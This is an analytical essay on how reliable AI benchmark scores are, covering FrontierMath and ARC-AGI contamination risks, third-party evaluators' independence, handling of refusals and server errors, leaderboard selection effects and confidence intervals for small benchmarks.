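|---|---|---|
| Developer has the statements but not the solutions | 53 problems in the old FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Solve the problems and train on the results |
| Developer has neither | 20 problems in the old Tier 4 | Train on similar problems; keep the prompts sent during a test |
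| Tasks come from private code | The commercial part of SWE-bench Pro | Train on similar code; keep the prompts |
| Tests run offline | ARC-AGI-2's private set | Train on the public tasks |

Withholding only the solutions protects a benchmark less as models improve. In 2024, a developer would have had to pay specialists to solve FrontierMath problems, but a current model can solve most of them.

Fixes for private code aren't on the web. Jain prefers private code for this reason, since testers can leave web search on and let models work as they normally would. The argument is sound, although Cursor has an interest in it because its own benchmark, CursorBench, uses private code. The main drawback of private code is that outsiders can't inspect the tasks.

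The tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that came before the ARC-AGI-3 games, have three levels of secrecy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 400 public training tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. It keeps the private tasks for a competition whose entries run under its control, so the leading commercial models can't take this more secure test unless their developers hand over the models themselves. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the private set in December and that all the winning programs can run offline. ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-6.2 a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but the two scores come from different tasks, so they don't show which system is better.

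### What leaks through a developer's servers

When an outside group tests a commercial model, it sends every problem to the developer. ARC Prize requires developers to agree to "zero data retention", a promise to delete the prompts and replies. It also turns off web search, since a model's search queries could reveal the tasks to other companies. ARC Prize acknowledges that tasks may still leak over time, and releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

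Epoch's October 2025 test of Tier 4 was less secure. The three models were not yet available through an API, so Epoch entered the problems by hand in the web apps of OpenAI, Google and xAI, with search switched on. The companies' servers therefore received the statements of all 48 private problems, including the held-out ones, but not the solutions.

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts to its new model Claude Fable 5 for 30 days to help detect misuse, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept its tasks for 30 days. In September, Anthropic said that a new system would eventually restore zero retention (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). By November, ARC Prize had published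 results for Claude Fable 5.2.

ARC Prize also watches for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models usually do better on the public tasks because developers can train on them, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked too. This works for ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier, but the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3 are harder than the semi-private ones, so a leak of the semi-private tasks would widen the gap. The gap also shrinks as models approach 100% on both sets, so the method is of little use for a saturated benchmark.

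Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar tasks if the format is public. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, did much better on that benchmark than earlier models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that Anthropic used the actual tasks. On Witness, another private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. This suggests that some of its gain was specific to ARC-AGI-3, but the two benchmarks may also test somewhat different skills.

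### Who had FrontierMath's answers

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, owns its original problems and reports its own models' scores on them. Epoch AI did not explain this arrangement publicly until it published *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* in January 2025.

The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot version. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems and received the statements and solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Under the contract, Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else.

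Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and did not have it when announcing the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI gave permission shortly before 20 December, when it announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the paper, but disclosed that OpenAI had the problems and solutions only after critics raised the matter online a month later.

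The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential. Most of them believed only Epoch would use their work, according to the critics cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch said the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically.

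Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the FrontierMath problems. Critics asked for a written agreement, which would have been easier to enforce, but outsiders could not have checked whether OpenAI kept either one. An agreement about training also leaves a company that has hundreds of hard problems and their answers free to test every experimental model on them and keep the methods that score best, which Balunovic and colleagues would count as contamination. OpenAI staff said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3. Still, OpenAI could measure its progress on the benchmark whenever it liked, while its competitors could not.

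Epoch's main safeguard was a holdout of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the statements but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalising this set in January 2025, so nobody could have used it to check o3's December 2024 score. By early 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of 20 problems.

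Epoch AI states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected version.

### What a held-out comparison can show

Contamination should raise a model's score on the problems OpenAI had, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on those in Tier 4.

| Tier 4 problems | Solved | Not solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 that OpenAI had | 7 | 21 | 25% |
| 20 held out | 11 | 9 | 55% |

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such an uneven split if the 18 solved problems were scattered at random among the 48. The probability that at least 11 of them would be among the 20 held-out problems is

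$$\sum_{x=11}^{18}\frac{\binom{20}{x}\binom{28}{18-x}}{\binom{48}{18}} \approx 0.035$$

The p-value is about 0.07 when splits at least as unlikely in the other direction are included, so the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Contamination would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

This is mildly reassuring, but the test could have missed a lot of contamination. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 of the 20 held-out problems, so it would have had to solve at least 24 of the 28 exposed problems (86%) for its score on those to be higher by a statistically significant margin. If it could solve 55% of both sets without contamination, and contamination had raised its score on the exposed set to 80%, the test would probably not have detected the difference.

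The comparison also assumes that the two sets are equally hard. The held-out problems may be easier, which could hide contamination in the exposed set. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5 Pro also did better on the held-out problems. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 held-out problems and three of the 28 exposed ones. These results aren't independent evidence, because all three models attempted the same problems, but they make it more likely that the sets differ in difficulty.

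Epoch could check this with models from other companies, which have had neither set of solutions. If such a model solved 10% of the exposed problems and 50% of the held-out ones, the 40-point gap would reflect a difference in difficulty, and GPT-5.4 Pro's smaller gap of 30 points would be weak evidence of contamination. If the other model solved about 25% and 55%, its gap would match GPT-5.4 Pro's, and there would be no sign of contamination.

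Tiers 1–3 have more problems, and the difference goes the other way. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had (about 123 of 237) and 42% of the rest (about 22 of 53). The p-value is about 0.2, so this could easily be chance, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −4 to +25 points, which is consistent with either no contamination or a great deal. OpenAI also had the statements of the held-out problems in these tiers, so the comparison can detect only the effect of having the solutions.

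FrontierMath's errors provide another test for leaked answers, because a model that has memorised the recorded answers will match even the wrong ones. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from 35% to more than 70% after Epoch corrected the problems. If OpenAI had trained it on the old solutions, it should have passed many of the faulty problems before the correction, and its score should have risen much less. The rise is only rough evidence against this, because some of the faults were in the problem statements rather than the answers. Epoch could make the evidence much stronger by counting how often each company's models matched answers that later proved wrong.

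### What secrecy costs

Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't reproduce results on a private benchmark and that its owner may give some companies better access than others. FrontierMath has both problems. Private benchmarks can also be expensive, and Humanity's Last Exam needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract contributors.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Epoch corrected 42% of FrontierMath's problems 19 months after the benchmark was announced, and during that time mathematicians outside the project could read only a few sample problems. Anyone can audit a published benchmark, and one independent reviewer found faults in SWE-bench Pro a day after OpenAI recommended it. But publication doesn't guarantee a quick correction, since SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI's audit.

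The benefits of secrecy probably outweigh these drawbacks for a benchmark meant to last several years, if independent experts can inspect the problems in confidence and no developer gets special access. Problems from a new competition are a cheaper way to compare new models quickly, and anyone can check the results.

Developers can also publish a private benchmark once models have nearly saturated it, because there is then much less to protect. FrontierMath has reached that point, and publishing it would let mathematicians check every problem and answer. But Epoch would need OpenAI's written permission to publish the original 300 problems.

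## Having an outside party run the test

In a third-party evaluation, someone other than the model's developer runs the test, so the developer no longer decides how much effort to put into the test or which result to announce. The developer still has some influence because the evaluator needs access to the model, usually runs it on the developer's servers, and sometimes receives money from the developer.

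### Who the evaluators are

| Evaluator | Funding | Access to models | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Mostly grants, with some paid work for AI companies | Public models, and some before release | Scores and settings, with full logs where the problems are public |
| Artificial Analysis | Sells reports and private testing | Public models, and some before release | Scores, costs, prompts and methods |
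| ARC Prize | Donations, including some from AI companies | Models it selects, some before release | Scores, costs and outputs on public tasks |
| METR | Donations, but none from AI companies | Public models, and more by agreement with developers | Time horizons and risk assessments |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Public models, and some before release by agreement | Selected results, mostly on dangerous capabilities |
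| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | American government | Public models, and some before release by agreement | Selected results, mostly on security |

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists about $48 million in grants since 2022 from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. It also lists projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI but gives no amounts for them, so readers can't tell how much Epoch depends on the companies it tests. One of the OpenAI projects is a 2026 audit of FrontierMath's data. Epoch also holds some AI and semiconductor stocks in a diversified portfolio.

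Artificial Analysis earns its money from subscriptions and private benchmarking, and some of the benchmarking customers are AI companies. Its founders said in Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that nobody pays to appear on the public leaderboard. The company lists Nat Friedman, who funded the FrontierMath pilot, among its backers.

ARC Prize accepts money and computing credits from the companies it tests, and discloses these contributions. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review the testing policy, but not each result.

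METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies. These can be worth a lot, since Epoch's attempts at 68 Erdős problems with GPT-6 Astra alone cost over $220,000. METR has also said it never meant to claim to have audited anything (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*). An auditor can normally demand documents, while METR depends on what a developer agrees to provide.

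The two government institutes don't need customers or donors, but they too have relied on developers' cooperation for early access. In late 2024, they jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published reports on both. The American institute didn't need permission to test DeepSeek's models in 2025, because anyone can download their weights.

### Getting the model

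Developers decide which evaluators get access to a model before release and for how long. Some evaluators get none, some get less than a week, and others get more than 20 working days. Developers also decide how much to disclose about the model's training and their own test results, information that would help evaluators spot odd scores.

Lack of time can also hurt the developer. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, Epoch AI was in a hurry and did not retry failed requests on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Eight of the 48 problems had network errors or timeouts, and Grok 4 scored 2% by solving one problem. If those eight requests had gone through and Grok 4 had solved them all, it would have scored 19%.

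After a model is released, an evaluator can buy access like any other customer. If the weights are public, the evaluator can also choose who hosts the model. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, so that DeepSeek would not receive the FrontierMath problems. Epoch first checked on public benchmarks that the model did equally well on Fireworks. But Fireworks' servers failed so often that Epoch used only a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3.

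The evaluator also has to make sure it is testing the right model. A developer that provides private access before release could serve a stronger model than the one customers will get. Artificial Analysis guards against this by opening accounts that developers can't trace to it and repeating its tests on the public service, which it calls a "mystery shopper" policy. Latent Space reports that no developer has objected, because each wants to be sure competitors aren't cheating.

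### Choosing the settings

The effort setting can affect a score more than the choice of model. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 58 at its lowest effort and 66 at its highest on an index that combines several benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at its highest effort, so Fable 5.1 could rank above or below it depending on the setting. Developers influence the settings that outside testers use by recommending them. Artificial Analysis uses each developer's suggested temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and Epoch limited the length of Grok 4's replies on xAI's advice.

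Evaluators can use their own harness or the developer's. Artificial Analysis runs coding agents in the developers' harnesses, such as Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code for Anthropic's (Artificial Analysis), but it uses its own harness for all models when it tests office work.

Even a neutral harness can put one company's models at a disadvantage. OpenAI advises testers to use its newer Responses interface instead of the older Chat Completions interface. The newer one can carry a model's private reasoning from one step to the next. Epoch AI lists the older interface in its description of how it tests OpenAI's models. If Epoch still uses it, those models may do worse in Epoch's multi-step tests than in OpenAI's own.

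Budgets limit what an evaluator can find out. ARC Prize's policy caps each run on its semi-private tasks at $10,000 and allows only one run per configuration. But all twelve GPT-6 Astra runs it published for ARC-AGI-3 cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000, so the policy either is out of date or has unstated exceptions. Free credits from a developer let an evaluator run more tests, so a developer that gives more credits may get a more thorough evaluation.

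### Refusals, substitutes and server errors

When evaluators tested Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, it was unclear which model was answering. Anthropic's software screened each prompt for dangerous subjects, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log entry.

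When a model refuses some questions and a substitute answers them, the evaluator can count the substitute's answers, count the refusals as failures, or leave those questions out. Artificial Analysis (2026) counted the substitute's answers on Humanity's Last Exam and gave Fable 5 a score of 53%. The substitute, Opus, answered 9% of the questions. Opus scored about 46% on the whole test. If it did equally well on the questions it took over, it supplied about 4 of the 53 points. Fable 5 would then score 49% with refusals counted as failures, and 54% on the questions it answered itself.

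Whether refusals count as failures matters far more in subjects that trigger the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models, published scores both ways. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall result only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.2% to 55.6%, which moved it from second place to 94th.

The score with the substitute is most useful to customers who will use the same service. Someone who wants to know what Fable 5 itself can do needs a test with the safeguards off, which usually requires the developer's help. The score on unrefused questions is a poor replacement for that test because the refused questions are concentrated in a few subjects.

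Developers' figures for how often a substitute steps in are hard to check. Anthropic said it happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis reported about 8% of tasks and, for Fable 5.1, about 4% of output tokens. The units differ, so the figures don't show whether Anthropic's number was wrong or whether the newer model refuses less often.

Server errors raise a similar problem. Epoch has marked some unanswered problems as wrong after at least ten retries. Artificial Analysis retries up to 30 times, reviews any questions that still fail, and withholds the result if errors have distorted it. Leaving failed questions out instead of marking them wrong can inflate a score, because the omitted questions may be the harder ones. ARC Prize finds that timeouts are more common at high effort, and a model probably takes longest on the problems that are hardest for it.

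### Grading, logs and publication

A language model used as a grader may favour answers from its own developer's models. For its main test of office work, Artificial Analysis therefore uses panels of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each check is graded by only one of them, the same one for every model. This spreads any favouritism across the three developers, but a developer with no model on the panel could still be at a disadvantage.

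Other people can check an evaluator's work by reading its logs. Epoch publishes every exchange with the model on most of the benchmarks it runs, behind a test that keeps out bots collecting training data. For FrontierMath, it publishes logs only for the ten public problems in Tiers 1–3. ARC Prize publishes replays of the games its models play. Many developers hide their models' private reasoning, which limits what readers can learn from logs.

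A developer can find real mistakes if the evaluator shows it the results before publication. OpenAI found after publication that ARC-AGI-3's harness was discarding its model's reasoning, and an earlier exchange might have prevented some confusion. But developers mostly complain about scores that are too low, so correcting only what they report will push scores up. An evaluator can reduce this bias by applying each correction to every model it affects. ARC Prize tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback, which would let them use its private tasks to improve a model.

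The last decision is whether to publish. ARC Prize commits to publishing within 30 days of a model's release, or of the end of the test if the model is already public, and does not let sponsors delay publication. Epoch AI publishes its research by default, according to its *Making sense of AI*. xAI paid for the Grok 4 evaluation and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the 2% score.

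Google likewise paid for Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, and Epoch kept editorial control. The report describes record scores on FrontierMath but also a wrong answer to a grade-school word problem. One mathematician tried the model on eight problems from his research, and in six cases it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the result it claimed. Including these failures is good evidence that Google did not control the text, although a company can still commission reports only on models it expects to do well.

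### Why honest testers get different scores

OpenAI reported in early 2025 that o3-mini solved 32% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the public version at high effort and got 11%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power, or that the two may have tested different problems.

The choice of problems can explain only part of the gap between OpenAI's 32% and Epoch's 11%. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, on which 32% is about 58 correct answers. Epoch used 290 private problems. If these included the earlier 180, except for at most ten that Epoch had made public, a model that repeated OpenAI's result would have solved at least 48 of the 290, or 17%, even if it failed every added problem. Epoch's 11% is about 32 problems.

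Judging by tier, the added problems were also not much harder for o3-mini. Tier 3 grew from 25% to 40% of the benchmark, but in OpenAI's test the model solved 28% of Tier 3 problems and about 33% of the rest. At those rates, the new mix would have lowered its score by only about 1 point.

The remaining explanations for the gap are the harness and the computing power. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician at the time, read reasoning traces from OpenAI's run and found them extremely long. The model used the extra length to catch its own mistakes. OpenAI had also published a score of 10% or less for o3-mini in a plainer test, which is close to Epoch's result. Both figures can therefore be accurate, but customers could not get the performance behind the 32%.

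The gap can appear even when the same outsider runs both tests, as it did with the larger model o3. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private tasks at about $200 per task, and 88% at about $20,000 per task. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at medium effort on the same set. The released version was a different model and ran with much less computing power. The more expensive preview run would have exceeded ARC Prize's current spending limit before finishing one task.

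In 2026, news reports caused confusion by comparing two correct ARC-AGI-3 scores from different harnesses. They set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, from the harness with OpenAI's memory features, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard harness. Astra had scored 62.7% in the standard harness, so the like-for-like gain was about 55 percentage points, not 92. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had published the misleading comparison itself.

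Smaller gaps are common and often impossible to trace. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch blames differences in settings, but says testers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

An outside evaluator can run every test properly and still publish a misleading ranking if developers choose which results count. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of Chatbot Arena, an LMArena website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, much like a chess player's.

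"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest rating would on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 20 points if the standard error is 10. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart.

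Access to the votes was also unequal. By the paper's estimate, Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Developers can use this data to train models that the site's voters will like.

LMArena replied that any developer could test models before release, that it had described this policy publicly, and that several of the paper's figures were wrong. It also said it lists only publicly available models, and that votes cast after release correct a lucky rating. LMArena later said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

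New votes remove the luck, so the reply answers the statistical part of the criticism, but a company still gains an advantage by choosing, from 27 versions, the one whose style voters like best. That version really is more popular on the site, but it may be no better at anything else. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, though this doesn't affect the argument about selection.

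A model's ranking can also depend on which version is tested. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, tuned for conversation, ranked near the top of the LMArena leaderboard, but the version people could download ranked far lower. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

### Four kinds of independence

People often call a score "independent" without saying in what respect. An evaluation can be independent in who pays for it, who owns the problems, who runs the model and who may publish the result.

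| Evaluation | Who pays | Who owns the problems | Who runs the model | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini on FrontierMath, 32% | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| o3-mini on FrontierMath, 11% | Mostly Epoch's donors | OpenAI | Epoch | Epoch |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, 29% | Google | OpenAI | Epoch | Epoch |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% | ARC Prize's donors, including AI companies | ARC Prize | ARC Prize | ARC Prize |

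The Deep Think evaluation shows that funding a test, owning its problems, and controlling the report can be separate roles. Google paid for the test, its competitor owned the problems, and neither company controlled what Epoch wrote.

The right to publish is probably the most important of the four. An evaluator that is paid by a developer but must publish every result is more useful to the public than an unpaid one that needs the developer's approval to publish, because the developer can block unfavourable results. Ownership of the problems matters most when the owner's models are also being tested.

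Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid for their work, as in more established industries. Evaluations are expensive, and donors may not fund them indefinitely. But an evaluator that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its current contract guarantees editorial control. A fee fixed before the test and paid regardless of the result would reduce this pressure but not remove it.

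### When the developer should run the test

Developers usually know best how to get good performance from their own models. They know how they trained the model to use tools and manage its memory, and they can afford long runs. An outsider without these advantages may get a lower score, which could be falsely reassuring in a safety decision. Developers can also test models that no outsider can reach, including those they use only internally, early enough to change the model or delay its release.

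Developers' knowledge of their own models also makes their scores hard to trust. Without reporting a false number, a developer can try several harnesses and report the best result, leave out benchmarks on which its model did badly, and put less effort into testing competitors' models. Outsiders can't repeat the test if the harness is private, and customers may never get the same performance.

A good compromise is for the outsider to run the model in both kinds of harness, as ARC Prize now does. When only the developer can run the model, the developer can at least publish its settings, the number of runs and all the benchmarks it tried.

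Outside audits are also becoming a requirement in the United States. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An Illinois law requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. These audits concern safety practices, so an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its testing procedures without checking any capability scores.

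## How far a score can vary by chance

Even a careful tester who runs the same model twice on the same benchmark will usually get two different scores, partly because the model may solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. The builders could also have chosen other, equally suitable items on which the model would have scored higher or lower, and repeating the run does not reveal this variation. Averaging over more runs reduces the variation between runs, but only adding items reduces the variation from the choice of items.

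Whether the choice of items matters depends on the claim. Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, separates accuracy on the exact items in a benchmark from accuracy on all items of that kind. If the claim is only that GPT-6 Astra can solve the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, only run-to-run noise matters. A claim about very hard mathematics problems in general is also subject to noise from the choice of problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes an exception for a model that solves an important open problem, because nobody will object that the sample size was one.

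### An interval for one score

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true success rate. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* items right in one run, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The usual 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If many testers each drew a fresh set of items and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. Miller (2024) recommends this method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, and it works well with thousands of items.

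It works badly on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models whose true success rates they knew. With 100 items, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

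with *z* = 1.96 for 95%. The formula moves the centre of the interval towards 50% and never goes below 0% or above 100%. Tier 4 shows why this matters:

| Model | Correct | Score | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41 of 41 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 91.4% to 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 of 41 | 97.6% | 92.8% to 102.3% | 87.4% to 99.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 of 41 | 87.8% | 77.8% to 97.8% | 74.5% to 94.7% |

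The usual method implies that GPT-6.1 Sol could never fail a problem of this kind and that Astra might solve more than 100% of them. The two methods give nearly the same result when a test has many hundreds of items and the score is not close to 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is therefore the safer default for a single run with right-or-wrong marks. It doesn't suit partial credit or averages over several runs. In those cases, a tester can calculate the standard error from each item's average score.

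Both methods assume that the items are a random sample from a larger pool. Epoch AI commissioned the Tier 4 problems and kept ones that a model had failed to solve, so these intervals apply at best to other problems that the same process would have produced.

### How much repeated runs differ

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much SWE-bench Verified scores vary between identical runs. The study tested three open-weight models in two harnesses, each at two temperatures, and ran all 500 items ten times in every configuration. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a published gain of 2 or 3 points based on single runs may be due to chance.

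Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose the most likely next token, did not remove the noise. Rounding errors in the hardware and the way servers group requests can still change a token, and one changed token can change everything after it. In two runs at temperature 0, a model had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. The first 93 tokens were the same in both runs. In one run, the model then wrote that it would "search for" the class, looked in a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote that it would "check" the source code, searched the whole directory and solved the task.

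An overall score can stay steady even when results on individual items vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one coding agent's overall score had a standard deviation of less than 1 point out of 100 across five runs, but the agent passed 16 of the 32 items in some runs and failed them in others.

On a single task, chance variation in scores can be larger than the differences between systems. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The score was the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. A typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the averages of the best and worst pairings were 0.0095 apart. When two pairings were compared using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead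 28% to 44% of the time.

### Real-SWE: 640 runs but only ten tasks

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from private code that the company licensed from businesses. One task is to repair a billing service so that each business charges the right tax. Specific Labs tested eight combinations of model and harness and ran each one eight times on every task, for a total of 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8% (31 of 80 runs), GPT-6 Astra second with 33.8% (27 of 80) and GPT-5.6 Sol last with 16.2% (13 of 80).

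Miller's formula shows how much the repeated runs help. If a tester runs each of *n* items *K* times, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{items}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}}$$

where the first variance measures how much the model's chance of success differs from item to item, and the second how much its result on one item varies between runs. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so the variances are 1/12 and 1/6.

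| Design | Runs per model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, one run each | 10 | 15.8 points |
| 10 tasks, eight runs each | 80 | 10.2 points |
| 10 tasks, unlimited runs | unlimited | 9.1 points |
| 80 tasks, one run each | 80 | 5.6 points |

Running each of the 10 tasks eight times removes most of the run-to-run noise, and more runs per task would help little. Running 80 different tasks once each would nearly halve the standard error, but licensing and preparing the 70 additional tasks would cost far more than the runs.

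The real variances for Real-SWE may differ from Miller's, but they are bounded. If all ten tasks were equally hard for Fable 5.1, its 80 runs would count as 80 independent results, and its 95% interval would extend about 11 points either side of its score. If all eight runs of each task gave the same result, the 80 runs would count as only ten independent results, and the interval would extend about 30 points either side. Fable 5.1 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 18 successful runs, and three tasks could account for all 18. It beat Astra by four successful runs, which is half the runs on a single task.

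Some leaderboards report intervals that cover only run-to-run noise. Wang criticises the Terminal-Bench paper for doing this. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). DeepSWE runs each task four times and reports what Epoch AI calls a run-to-run interval. Such an interval shows how much the score would change if someone repeated the test, but it is too narrow for a claim about programming in general.

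### Items that fail together

Eight runs of one task are an extreme case of related results. Different items can also be related, as when several bug reports come from the same project or several Erdős problems concern Sidon sets. One wrong assumption about the project, or one missing technique for Sidon sets, may cause a model to fail all the related items, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated items.

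Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}}(s_i-\bar{s})(s_j-\bar{s})}$$

Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two items from the same group, and *s̄* is the average score. For every such pair, the formula multiplies the two scores' differences from the average. When a model tends to pass or fail related items together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

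Even a weak correlation between results in the same group matters when groups are large. Suppose each of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified supplied about 42 of its 500 items, and results within a project had a correlation of 0.05. The variance of the score would be 1 + 41 × 0.05, or about 3, times what it would be if the results were independent, and the standard error would be about 1.7 times as large.

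Twelve groups are also too few for the correction to be reliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered standard errors still understated the uncertainty on small tests. Only a Bayesian method that gave each group its own success rate produced accurate intervals. The simulated data matched that method's assumptions exactly, so the method may do less well on real benchmarks.

### Comparing two models on the same items

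The intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 overlap, but that doesn't show whether one model is better. If two independent scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.9 standard errors apart, but a gap of 2.8 standard errors is enough to be statistically significant.

A paired comparison is more sensitive, because it compares the models item by item and so removes luck that affects both. Both cases below use invented numbers for models A and B on the same 100 items:

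| Invented results | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models solve the item | 61 | 47 |
| Only A solves it | 9 | 23 |
| Only B solves it | 1 | 15 |
| Neither solves it | 29 | 15 |
| Scores of A and B | 70% and 62% | 70% and 62% |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.26 |

Items that both models solve or both fail don't show which is better. If the models were equally good, A and B would be equally likely to solve each remaining item, like a coin toss. Ten tosses split at least as unevenly as 9 to 1 about 2% of the time, so A is probably better in case 1. In 38 tosses, splits at least as uneven as 23 to 15 are common, so case 2 is weak evidence that A is better, even though the scores are the same as in case 1.

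On Tier 4, Astra missed one problem and Fable 5.1 missed five. The evidence for Astra is strongest if Fable 5.1 also missed the problem Astra missed, which leaves four problems that only Astra solved. That split has a p-value of 0.125. Even a perfect score for Astra against Fable 5.1's 36 would give 0.06, so the difference can't reach the usual 0.05 level however the missed problems overlap. Astra may well be better at mathematics, but one run of each model on 41 problems can't establish that.

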